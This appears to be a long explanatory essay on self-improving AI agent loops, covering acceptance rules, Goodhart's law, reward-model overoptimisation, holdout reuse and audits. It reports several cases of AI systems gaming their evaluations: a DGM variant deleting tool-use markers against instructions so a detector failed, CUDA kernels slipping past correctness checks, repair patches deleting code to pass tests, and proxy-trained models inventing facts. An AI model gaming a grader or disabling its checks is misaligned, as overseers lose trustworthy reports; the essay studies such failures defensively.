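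The model's judgement of its own work seems to have contributed little to the large gain on SWE-Bench Pro. The chosen candidate scored about the same as the average of the three, and even the worst reached 73%, so RHO succeeded there because the proposals were good. On the other two benchmarks, the chosen candidate beat the average by 2 and 3 points, which is too little to show that the model can reliably recognise the best one.

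The judge may also accept too many changes. It sees both harnesses as well as both attempts, so it may favour a candidate because its instructions look sensible. Any average above zero is enough for an edit to be accepted, so a slight bias towards the new version could lead to a useless edit being kept.

It is less clear that RHO would do as well every time. When Pan's team chose the ten tasks only for difficulty or only for variety, the harness hardly improved on the original. Leaving out the search for contradictions gave 56% on SWE-Bench Pro, below the starting score. Repeated runs of the whole process would show how much of these large differences between variants is luck.

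The held-out tasks also closely resembled the ones RHO learned from, because the researchers had split each benchmark at random. The new harness for SWE-Bench Pro included the location of the testing environment's tools for the Go programming language, and it checked for leftover files that could spoil a submission. These features help an agent that keeps working in the same environment, but would help little elsewhere.

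### Why the two results differ

RHO edits tools as well as text, while the memory agents only add notes. When Pan and colleagues ran ReasoningBank with GPT-5.5 on the same benchmarks, its scores changed by only +2, +2 and −1 points, so a stronger model was not enough to make written lessons very useful. Being able to write tools was not enough for a large gain either, since the editor that read raw attempts could also write them and gained only one point on SWE-Bench Pro.

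That comparison suggests the diagnosis mattered most there. ReasoningBank draws its lessons from one attempt at one task, while RHO uses three new attempts at each of ten tasks and instructs its editor to look for patterns across tasks and avoid fixes that apply to only one. RHO is therefore less likely to keep a strange lesson from a single failure, like the one about checking other accounts. On Terminal-Bench 2, however, diagnosis made almost no difference.

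The timing of the edits may matter too. RHO edits the harness only once, whereas a memory agent keeps writing notes while following its earlier ones, so a bad lesson can shape the experience the agent learns from next.

The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can detect its own mistakes. A coding agent can compile its program and run its own tests to find many mistakes without a grader, while a web agent that misreads an ambiguous request may see nothing wrong. This difference can't be the only factor, because Wang and colleagues' harness editor gained nothing on command-line tasks without unit tests. No published comparison here varies these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

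With scores from a grader, Meta-Harness reached 62% on SWE-Bench Pro after one round and 80% after ten. RHO reached 78% with about a third as many agent runs as those ten rounds took. Careful diagnosis can therefore make up for missing scores, at least where an agent can repeat its tasks safely. A coding agent can start again from a fresh copy of the software, but a billing assistant can't issue the same refund three times to see which attempt went best. It would have to practise on simulated customers, and any difference between their reactions and those of real customers would add a new error to its feedback.

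## What happens when the score is wrong in a consistent direction?

If simulated customers are easier to please than real ones, practising on more of them will not make the billing assistant's feedback less misleading. A loop that optimises such a score can produce whatever the score wrongly rewards. In the documented cases, the results ranged from partly false gains to programs that did not work.

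### Why more tasks do not remove the error

Suppose a model grades the assistant's answers. It passes every right answer and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but it passes 60% of wrong answers that cite a clause of the customer's contract, because the citation looks like evidence. Under its current configuration, the assistant cites nothing. The editor then adds a rule that every answer must cite a clause. The assistant starts to invent clauses and reason from them, so its true accuracy falls by 5 points.

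| Configuration | Right answers | Wrong answers that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 70% | 3% | 73% |
| Candidate | 65% | 21% | 86% |

The score rises by 13 points. If the candidate and the current configuration receive different grades on 30% of the questions, greedy acceptance keeps the candidate about four times in five with 20 questions, and almost always with 2,000. The larger set only removes the random variation that sometimes led the loop to reject a bad edit.

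The same grader also gives 73% and 86% on a held-out set. The measured overstatement is then zero on average, although the logged gain is 18 points too high. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that new inputs can expose memorised cases, but only a second evaluator can expose an edit that exploits the first.

If the grader passed 10% of all wrong answers, with or without a citation, the candidate would score 68.5% and the loop would reject it. Graders of code can have exploitable errors too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes code that silently discarded every error, which a model grader classed as a safety feature. A loop that used this grader could be rewarded for hiding errors.

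### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a metric can make it diverge from the goal. All four can occur in the billing assistant's loop.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for noise | A candidate wins because the 20 questions happen to suit it |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds | Longer answers are better up to a point, the grader rewards length, and edits push answers far beyond that point |
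| Causal | An intervention breaks the link that made the metric informative | Citations used to accompany right answers because the assistant had found the clause, but a rule now produces citations without the search |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal acts on the metric | Customers learn which complaints lead to refunds and submit them as corrections |

The forms often occur together. A larger selection set helps with the regressional form to the extent that the noise comes from the choice of tasks, but it does not help with the others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. A grader's scores can therefore match experts' judgements closely on the current configuration's answers but be wrong on the answers produced after a later edit.

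How much harm follows depends on the scorer's largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, and that long tails make harm more likely. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the scorer's accuracy among high-quality responses is what matters in training. A scorer's average agreement with human graders is a poor guide to both its largest errors and its accuracy among high-quality responses.

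### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements come from training with reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model so that they could measure true quality cheaply. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against the proxies.

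They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In both cases, Gao's team measured how far the output had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gold score changed as follows:

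- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimising and β how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that benefit. For best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. The team chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

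Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two scores to the regressional form and the eventual decline mainly to the extremal form. They did not expect their results to cover the adversarial form, because their GPT-3-era models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in d fits about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

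*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log M fitted the results closely, although log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxies. Over that range, √log M rises by only about 40%. Even this slow improvement requires labels that reflect the gold model's preferences. More answers labelled by the billing assistant's flawed grader would only train a proxy to reward citations.

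True quality does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with a penalty for moving away from the original model. True quality levelled off, but by the end 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score did not reflect real improvement. This is compatible with Gao's result, because Gao's team mostly trained without such a penalty and found that adding one had much the same effect as stopping training early.

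The same experiment shows how closely a model's behaviour follows the particular errors of its scorer. Neither of the two proxies checked facts. One rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The other rewarded displays of diligence. Models trained on it mostly explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it, and their correct answers to factual questions fell from 41% to 21% in one case and from 35% to 2% in the other. Agreement with users' false suggestions hardly changed, because neither proxy rewarded or penalised it. Training tends to increase the errors that a scorer rewards, and errors that it neither rewards nor penalises may persist.

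These experiments changed weights or selected single answers, so the formulas may not apply to edited configurations. Wahi illustrates the problem with an exact calculation over five possible answers. When the scorer overrated two rare, poor answers, best-of-n first raised true quality from 0.31 to 0.68 and then lowered it to 0.10. When the scorer overrated the most common bad answer, quality fell from the start. Quality also fell, to 0.04, with a deliberately limited stand-in for prompt editing. A small edit can therefore do great harm if the scorer overrates bad behaviour close to what the system already does.

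### Programs that passed the tests without working

Program-repair systems of the 2010s ran an early version of this loop, altering faulty code until it passed a set of tests. GenProg, the best known, reportedly repaired 55 of 105 faults in real programs. In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the faults.

For 37 of the 55 bugs that GenProg, an automatic program-repair system, was reported to have fixed, no patch produced the right output on the test inputs. The patches had passed because some evaluation scripts checked something weaker, such as whether the program had ended without an error code. Most of the patches just deleted functionality. Some removed features that users needed, and others introduced security holes. An MIT team confirmed the diagnosis with a system that could only delete functionality, which produced at least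 as many correct patches as GenProg.

In a side experiment, DGM's developers asked it to stop agents from inventing tool results, such as reporting tests they had never run. The scoring relied on markers that the agent's code placed around genuine tool use. One variant removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This raised its score because the detector could not work without them, but the underlying problem remained unsolved. The developers found the change by inspecting the variant's code and history.

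In February 2025, Sakana AI, which had helped to develop DGM, announced a system that searched for faster CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system scored each kernel on its speed, provided that its output matched a reference. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations. Outside programmers soon reran some of the kernels and found that one with a reported speedup of about 150 times was slower than the standard code. Sakana AI acknowledged that the search had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Those kernels were neither reliably correct nor as fast as reported.

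### Prompt and harness search in 2026

Wahi reports a production case in which a prompt edit raised the pass rate for an agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the explanations adopted vocabulary that a model grader scored more highly. The agent's precision in identifying defects, measured separately, did not improve, which showed that the gain was false. In another incident, corrupted labels led the optimiser to remove correct compliance rules. Even a grader that compared responses with the labels perfectly would have rewarded this change, because the errors were in the labels themselves.

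*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed case. Its system edited the harness of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve the agent's score on 103 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions with fixed answers. In round 10, the system added a tool that fetched the text of Wikipedia articles, which the existing browser tool had returned as blank pages. The score rose from 74.8% to 79.6%.

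One round later, an analysis of the traces showed that most of the newly solved tasks had benefited from real retrieval, but some had passed because their answers exploited regularities in the format the grader expected. The system then restricted the tool to tasks where a second retrieval route could confirm its output. Chen and colleagues do not say how many tasks were affected or how much of the gain remained after the restriction. All their results come from the tasks used in the search, so the effect on new questions is also unknown.

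The edit had passed every check before adoption. A model reviewer approved it, the new tool had worked in a trial, and no regression was detected. A regression test offers little protection against this kind of error, because an edit that exploits the grader makes more tasks pass.

HarnessX's regression check also tended to miss partial declines in a task's success rate, because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. A task whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% still passes this check 84% of the time, compared with 99% before. In a run with GPT-5.4 on GAIA, the score peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and ended at 49.5%, although the system was supposed to reject any edit that broke a solved task. Chen's team attribute the drop to many small losses that the check missed.

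### When the editor can alter the measurement

Manheim and Garrabrant call direct interference with a score "metric manipulation" and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades. It is a causal form of Goodhart's law, and it becomes adversarial when an agent does it in response to an incentive. An editor that is asked to raise a score and can change how the score is produced may arrive at manipulation through ordinary trial and error, without any wish to deceive.

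An altered measurement is worse than a flawed grader in two ways. It can give any configuration a perfect score, whereas a flawed grader's scores usually still depend somewhat on quality. Greedy acceptance will also never replace a configuration that has a perfect score, because no candidate can score higher, so the loop stops improving while its log shows perfect scores.

The limits of the measurement are also hard to define. DGM's scoring depended on records that the agent's own code produced, so protecting only the program that added up the points would not have been enough. Chen and colleagues include the rules for judging outcomes and event recording among the nine editable parts of a harness. They report edits to all nine, although each benchmark had its own fixed scoring method.

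### Are such cases rare, visible and repairable?

Some evidence supports the view that exploits are too rare to matter much. On SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues found that most failures were incomplete repairs, not attempts to game the tests, and they credit protections that stopped the agent from editing test files. When Wang, Du and colleagues examined 228 pairs of answers that differed mainly in their proxy scores, they found little self-praise and no text addressed to the grader. But their models had only one to two billion parameters, and a more capable editor may find exploits that these models could not.

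No one has published a reliable rate of grader exploits for self-editing systems, and the rate that matters is the share among accepted edits, not all edits. Suppose that of every 100 edits to the billing assistant, four are real improvements, two exploit the grader, and the loop accepts only these six. A third of the accepted edits are then exploits. Once most of the useful changes have been made, perhaps only one edit in 100 still helps. If two still exploit the grader, the share rises to two thirds. GenProg's results were so poor because correct repairs were hard to find and the tests were easy to satisfy.

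A second reply is that people can read the edits. This helped with DGM, where removing the markers was a visible change that broke an explicit instruction. It helps less when an edit looks harmless, such as an instruction to use certain professional terms, or when it adds a useful tool that also produces some false passes. The CUDA results attracted attention because they were implausibly good. A false speedup of 5% would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. As Wahi notes, a readable prompt can still have effects that are hard to foresee, so someone has to examine the system's behaviour as well as the text.

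Better tests can repair a flaw in the score. Sakana AI tightened its evaluation, and HarnessX added a second source of confirmation. But each repair came after someone had found the exploit, and a loop that keeps running will start to search the new test for weaknesses. Adding more graders may not solve this, because several models can all give higher scores to long answers or familiar phrases.

Some checks can work before anyone knows what the flaw is. Wahi describes "canaries", tasks whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so that an agent should match it only if it has seen the hidden labels or the evaluation has failed in some other way. Canaries can raise false alarms, and they will miss exploits that do not affect them, such as the billing assistant's invented citations.

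Regularly comparing the score with a better measure covers more cases. Wang, Du and colleagues audited some answers during training by replacing the proxy score with the gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy score had been far too high. With the expected penalty held constant, auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the trained model's win rate by about 4 points, while rare audits with large penalties were barely better than none. When the audits targeted answers above a fixed suspicion threshold, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, a first sign that training had adapted to the rule. Random audits were as effective per check as targeted ones, and a model cannot avoid them by staying below a threshold. For the billing assistant, this would mean having an expert regularly grade a random sample of its answers, including those that already pass.

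## Can a stricter rule for accepting changes prevent the problem?

Expert audits can expose a flawed grader. A loop can guard against random error by requiring stronger evidence before it replaces its current configuration. Such rules stop most false changes, but none of the rules that Hu and Tang tested over whole runs produced reliably better final configurations than greedy acceptance. Exaggerated reports of progress are easier to correct, because this only requires scoring the configuration on tasks the loop never uses.

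### How PACE decides

Shawn designed PACE, published in June 2026, as a replacement for greedy acceptance. It treats each decision as a betting game:

1. The candidate starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Candidate and incumbent attempt the same task. If both get it right or both get it wrong, PACE skips it.
3. On a discordant task, PACE bets a fixed share of the current wealth on the candidate. If the candidate is the one that got the task right, the wealth grows by that share. Otherwise it shrinks by that share.
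4. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated risk of a false acceptance. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

Shawn bets half the current wealth each time and sets α to 0.05. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the candidate's wealth needs to reach 20.

| Wins | Losses | Final wealth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
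| 8 | 0 | 25.6 | Accept |
| 12 | 2 | 32.4 | Accept |
| 12 | 3 | 16.2 | Reject, unless the wealth reached 20 earlier |
| 5 | 3 | 0.95 | Reject |
| 4 | 0 | 5.1 | Reject |

In the third row, the order of wins and losses determines whether PACE accepts the candidate. If the three losses come first, the wealth never reaches 20. If a loss comes last, the wealth is 32.4 just before it, so PACE has already accepted the candidate.

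The fourth row is the billing assistant's candidate that repaired five of 20 answers and broke three. Greedy acceptance keeps it because its measured score rose by 10 points, while PACE rejects it whatever order the results come in. The last row has only four discordant tasks, too few for PACE to accept any change. A set of 40 tasks produces four on average when 10% are discordant. PACE needs at least eight, which would take about 80 tasks on average at that rate.

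### What the guarantee covers

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of the discordant tasks in the long run, so the game is fair or unfavourable and the average wealth never exceeds 1. The wealth therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Otherwise, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would profit on average, which is impossible in a fair or unfavourable game. This limit holds however often the loop checks the wealth, whereas an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated after every task, would give a false positive more than 5% of the time.

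The guarantee applies to one candidate, fixed in advance and tested on fresh tasks, and does not limit how many useless changes PACE accepts in a run. Among 80 useless candidates, it could accept four on average. Splitting the 5% risk equally among all 80 would raise the required wealth to 1,600, which would take 19 straight wins. Shawn tried a less crude correction across rounds, but at a strict setting it missed even a very large improvement.

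As Hu and Tang point out, the guarantee does not hold if the loop picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses tasks from earlier rounds. Suppose the editor has read eight of the assistant's failures on the selection set and copies the right answers into the prompt. The candidate wins those eight tasks and PACE accepts it, although it may be no better on any other question. Shawn's loop reuses its tasks, so the paper treats control over the whole run as something to test rather than a consequence of the theorem.

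A fixed bet of one half also makes small improvements hard to detect. Wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the discordant tasks. An edit that repairs 6% of answers and breaks 4% has a true gain of 2 points but wins only 60% of the discordant tasks, so PACE would accept it less than half the time even with an unlimited supply of tasks. A bet of one fifth would suit this edit best, but PACE would then need about 1,500 tasks on average to decide.

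No acceptance rule of this kind helps against a flawed grader. The edit that made the assistant cite contract clauses raised its score from 73% to 86% while its true accuracy fell. If that edit changes the grade on 30% of questions, it improves the grade on about 72% of those, and PACE accepts it after roughly 110 questions on average. It would pass more easily than the edit with a real gain of 2 points.

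### What PACE achieved in its own tests

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems. A separate model proposed one change to the prompt per round, and the loop tested every change on the same 40 tasks. Shawn used another 120 tasks only to check the decisions afterwards, and counted an accepted change as false if it brought no gain on them.

In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so that removing it would bring one very large improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42% were false. PACE removed the harmful instruction and changed nothing else. With the 1.5B model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance. PACE also needed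 about 18% fewer evaluations, because it can stop as soon as there is enough evidence.

An ordinary paired significance test on all 40 tasks also accepted no false changes and reached the same accuracy, so the stricter standard mattered more here than the betting. When Shawn introduced a milder fault that lowered accuracy by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of those points and greedy acceptance recovered all 18.

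The second experiment had no planted fault, and the models chose their words partly at random, as deployed agents usually do. Greedy acceptance now accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false. PACE accepted fewer than one per run. Two other sets of tasks, one on science questions, gave similar results.

Many of those false changes did little harm. The 3B model's accuracy ended where it had begun, although every change it accepted counted as false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points over three runs, and the 1.5B model lost 3.1, which was well within the variation between runs. Some changes may also have been small improvements that the check missed, since the typical error on 120 tasks is about 3 points when a change alters the result on 10% of them.

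### Stricter rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang's pre-registered study of small Qwen models also compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. All of them begin with the best-looking of four candidates.

The fixed-level test is McNemar's test, a paired significance test, at the 5% level. It requires at least five wins without a loss. Select-then-confirm chooses the candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

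The calibrated threshold uses earlier pilot runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are. For a single candidate, it accepts a measured gain above

−μv / (ns²),

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite (negative here), s the spread of the true effects, v the variance per task and n the number of tasks. If rewrites cost 2 points on average, with a spread of 3 points and v = 0.1, the threshold is about 14 points with 16 tasks and 0.9 points with 256. With several candidates per round, the rule also allows for the error they share.

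The table shows the results with 16 selection tasks, averaged over four combinations of model and task with eight runs each.

| Rule | Changes accepted in 32 runs | Real gain (points) | Final inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 69 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| Fixed-level test | 3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Calibrated threshold | 50 | 5.0 | 15.9 |

The fixed-level test removed most of the inflation, but mainly because it accepted almost no changes. On TREC, where rewriting helped most, the test reduced the real gain by 7.4 points with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points with the 7B model.

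The calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below it. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a substantial benefit from the calibrated threshold is unlikely. The calibrated threshold did worst on school mathematics, where its estimates came from a single pilot run. It accepted 15 changes there, nine of them harmful, while greedy acceptance accepted 16. With 64 selection tasks, greedy acceptance again had the highest average gain, at 9.3 points compared with 7.7 to 8.6 for the other rules.

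The rules did better on single decisions. Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules, including PACE as published, when they replayed single decisions on fresh tasks. The table gives the average change in held-out accuracy per decision, in points.

| Rule | 16 tasks | 64 tasks | 128 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | −0.47 | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.25 | +0.43 |
| Calibrated threshold | +0.28 | +0.52 | +0.66 |
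| Perfect knowledge of each candidate | +1.40 | +1.48 | +1.61 |

With 16 tasks, PACE avoided the loss by accepting almost nothing. By 64 tasks, it was no better than greedy acceptance. The calibrated threshold did best at every size, although its row omits one setting that had no separate pilot. The changes it accepted on 16 tasks were about as likely to be harmful as those accepted by greedy acceptance (59% and 58%), but it accepted a change in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance.

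### How both findings can hold

Shawn mainly counted false changes, while Hu and Tang compared the final configurations. These measures can lead to different conclusions even within one experiment. For example, Shawn's 1.5B model reached the same accuracy with the false changes as without them.

The loops also differed in the size of the improvements available. Removing a fault that lowers the score by 57 points produces so many wins on 40 tasks that almost any test will detect the improvement. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 models made much of their progress in smaller steps. A rewrite that repairs 15% of answers and breaks 5% has a true gain of 10 points, but on 16 tasks it averages 2.4 wins and 0.8 losses, far too few to pass any strict test. Greedy acceptance keeps many such changes along with some harmful ones, and when real improvements are this large, missing them lowers performance more than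 keeping the harmful changes does.

The same kind of paired test matched PACE in Shawn's experiment but missed most of the available gain on TREC in Hu and Tang's. Differences between the loops, including the number of tasks and the size of the possible improvements, must therefore account for much of the difference in results.

Another reason may be that Hu and Tang's loops scored each instruction once per task and kept the result, so lock-in may already have made greedy acceptance stricter. Shawn's second experiment probably measured the incumbent again for each comparison. With stored scores, every accepted change must add at least one correct answer, so 13 accepted changes on 40 tasks would raise the score by at least 32.5 points, which is hardly possible for a model already close to its best. Repeated measurement gives useless candidates a new chance to win every round, so a strict test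 has more useless changes to block.

Hu and Tang did not test the published PACE over whole runs. In their exploratory experiments, they tried a related betting test that adjusts its bet to the results so far. With 64 tasks on TREC, the 1.5B model gained 16.0 points under this test and 17.8 under greedy acceptance, while the 7B model gained 5.9 and 15.4. With 16 tasks, the test accepted no changes for the 1.5B model. On bank customers' messages, the 1.5B model's accuracy stayed at its starting level under the test, while greedy loops lost 4 to 5 points. That loss did not recur in the pre-registered runs. There were only three runs of each kind.

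A strict rule therefore makes the most sense when the configuration already works well and most rewrites would damage it. The exploratory betting test and Shawn's second experiment both support this, but neither started from a carefully developed prompt. Hu and Tang did restart loops from a competent instruction, but they used only greedy acceptance. We still lack a comparison of strict and greedy acceptance from a good starting prompt, which is the comparison that matters most for a system in regular use.

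### Protecting a test set from repeated use

Statisticians have also tried to make reusing test data safer by limiting what each test reveals. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a "reusable holdout". An analyst works freely on a training set but can query the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares the scores on the two datasets. If the scores are close, the program confirms only that. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the number of holdout examples, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

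For the billing assistant, the editor would measure its gains on the feedback questions, and Thresholdout would only check whether those gains also appear on the selection set. The editor could not learn which selection questions a change had fixed.

Dwork's team also proved that a dataset is safer to reuse when the answers drawn from it are short. If a loop reveals only whether it accepted each change, 20 rounds have about a million possible histories. If it accepts at most three changes, there are only 1,351. With fewer possible histories, the editor can learn less about the tasks, so a strict acceptance rule also makes reuse safer. The formal guarantee is still hard to obtain, because the risk of error in one test has to be multiplied by the number of histories, and a 5% risk is far too high when there are 1,351 of them.

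Machine-learning competitions face the same problem because participants submit many entries and see each score on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes publishing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so participants don't see small gains due to luck. With k submissions and n test examples, the leaderboard's largest error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the participant uses, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with √k.

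These guarantees require far more examples than the selection sets in this field contain. Blum and Hardt's explicit formula requires more than 30,000 examples to keep the error within 10 points over 80 submissions with 95% confidence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A system that develops many separate lineages, each with its own best score, resembles a participant with many accounts.

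The worst case may be rare, though. Blum and Hardt replayed the entries to a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, and found little overfitting. The ordinary leaderboard's errors were generally within the range expected from chance, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. Under a deliberate attack, however, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate and the Ladder did not.

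One competition is limited evidence, and we can probably infer little from it about a loop with 16 tasks, because competition test sets are usually much larger. Competition participants also see only a total score, while some editors read the failures on the same tasks that determine which changes are kept.

### Reporting the winner's score after the search

Researchers can still report a loop's progress accurately if it keeps greedy acceptance, but many apparently don't take enough care to do so. Hu and Tang cite Arce's 2026 audit of 41 papers, which found that studies commonly omit controls needed for valid results.

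*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) presents SIREN, a method that starts once the search has ended. SIREN freezes the list of surviving candidates and splits a separate pool of tasks in half. It uses one half to give better candidates more weight and measures the weighted candidates on the other half. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. A statistical procedure then gives a margin of error that also covers the uncertainty in choosing the weights.

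In tests of 11 open models on difficult mathematics and law questions, the highest score in the pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it. After random searches on law questions, the highest score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default in only 15 of 44 comparisons, while SIREN did so in 42.

This comparison favours SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting. The weights are nearly equal (a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more), so the reference is close to the average candidate's score. A winner can score above it by being better as well as by being lucky. A fairer benchmark is another method in the study, which also used ten splits but chose a single winner on one half and measured it on the other. Its estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest score in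 the pool. In two of the four combinations of subject and search method, more than half of the gap between the highest score and the reference therefore came from comparing a single winner with a near-average score. Someone who plans to deploy one prompt needs that prompt's score, which a single test on unused tasks provides.

SIREN's guarantee is also conditional on the completed search, so it does not cover how good a prompt the search would find if it ran again.

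### Measuring what happens when nothing changes

A different safeguard is to run an unchanged system through the whole evaluation and count the apparent improvements. Xu, Yan and colleagues (*Phantom Gains*, 2026) did this for a model that trains its own weights. They gave an untrained model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The model seemed to learn six problems and forget nine.

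The team also examined a popular measure of new abilities, the share of previously unsolved problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts after training. An untrained model scored 28% on this measure. Requiring two successes reduced its score to zero in one comparison, but the average over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself was 5.8%, so a single comparison can underestimate the noise.

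To fix this, the team pooled 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model and tested each problem against this larger baseline. The new test found no false improvements on evaluations of the untrained model that the team had set aside. It still detected real improvements. After training on a stronger model's answers, the model improved on 8 to 11 of the 22 hardest problems, compared with 0 to 2 after training on its own answers.

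These results concern weights, but the method is easy to apply to configuration edits. A self-editing loop could occasionally test a copy of its current configuration as a candidate, perhaps with only the whitespace changed. The share of copies accepted would show how often its rule accepts a candidate because of noise alone. This requires no theory about the noise, though a reliable estimate takes many copies.

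### A small audit set

The simplest remedy is to set aside some tasks and use them only to compare the original and current instructions. Hu and Tang made this comparison after 19 rounds and checked the estimated gain against 300 other held-out tasks. The table gives the typical error of each estimate (the root-mean-square error) in percentage points.

| Estimate of the loop's gain | Extra evaluations | Error with 16 selection tasks | Error with 256 selection tasks |
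|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | 0 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| The report, corrected for the winner's curse | 0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 tasks | 32 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 tasks | 128 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 tasks | 256 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection tasks, the loop's own report was too high by 10.8 points on average. An audit on 64 tasks removed this bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth as much compute as the search. Correcting each accepted change for the winner's curse took no extra compute and removed most of the average bias. However, this correction cannot remove the error that all candidates share on a reused set, so errors of up to 8.5 points remained in individual settings.

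The loop's own report can be more accurate than a small audit. This happened with 256 selection tasks and an audit on 64 tasks, because the report's remaining bias of 1.8 points added less error than the audit's noise.

Even the improved error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in these runs. A 64-task audit can expose a false gain of 20 points, but it is too small to establish whether a gain of 3 points is real. Hu and Tang estimate that this would take a few hundred tasks. The audit tasks also lose their value if developers use the result to choose between runs or decide when to stop, because the tasks then become another selection set.

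## Does it help to restrict what the system may change?

An acceptance rule judges an edit after it is written, but a loop can also restrict in advance how many changes a candidate may contain, how general they must be, which part of the configuration they may touch, and what they must leave unchanged. The best evidence for such limits comes from performance on unfamiliar tasks. In one controlled comparison, a limited search gained less than an unlimited one on the tasks used for selection, but much more on other benchmarks. Confining edits to one part of the configuration has had less consistent results.

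### Why fewer possible edits leave less room for noise

Statisticians reduce overfitting through regularisation, which penalises or forbids complicated models. A curve with 20 adjustable parameters can pass exactly through 20 noisy measurements and then predict the next one badly. A straight line cannot follow the noise so closely. Likewise, the more configurations an editor can reach, the more likely one of them is to suit the selection tasks by chance.

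Suppose the billing assistant's designers list 80 possible edits before anyone looks at the 120 selection questions. If the loop can build M different configurations from this list, then with 90% confidence none of them scores above its true accuracy by more than

√[(ln M + ln 10) / (2 · 120)].

| Edits allowed at once | Possible configurations | Limit on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81 | 17 |
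| Up to three | 85,401 | 24 |
| Any number | about 10²⁴ | 49 |

Like the earlier bound for prompts, these limits hold however often the loop reuses the questions, but they are loose.

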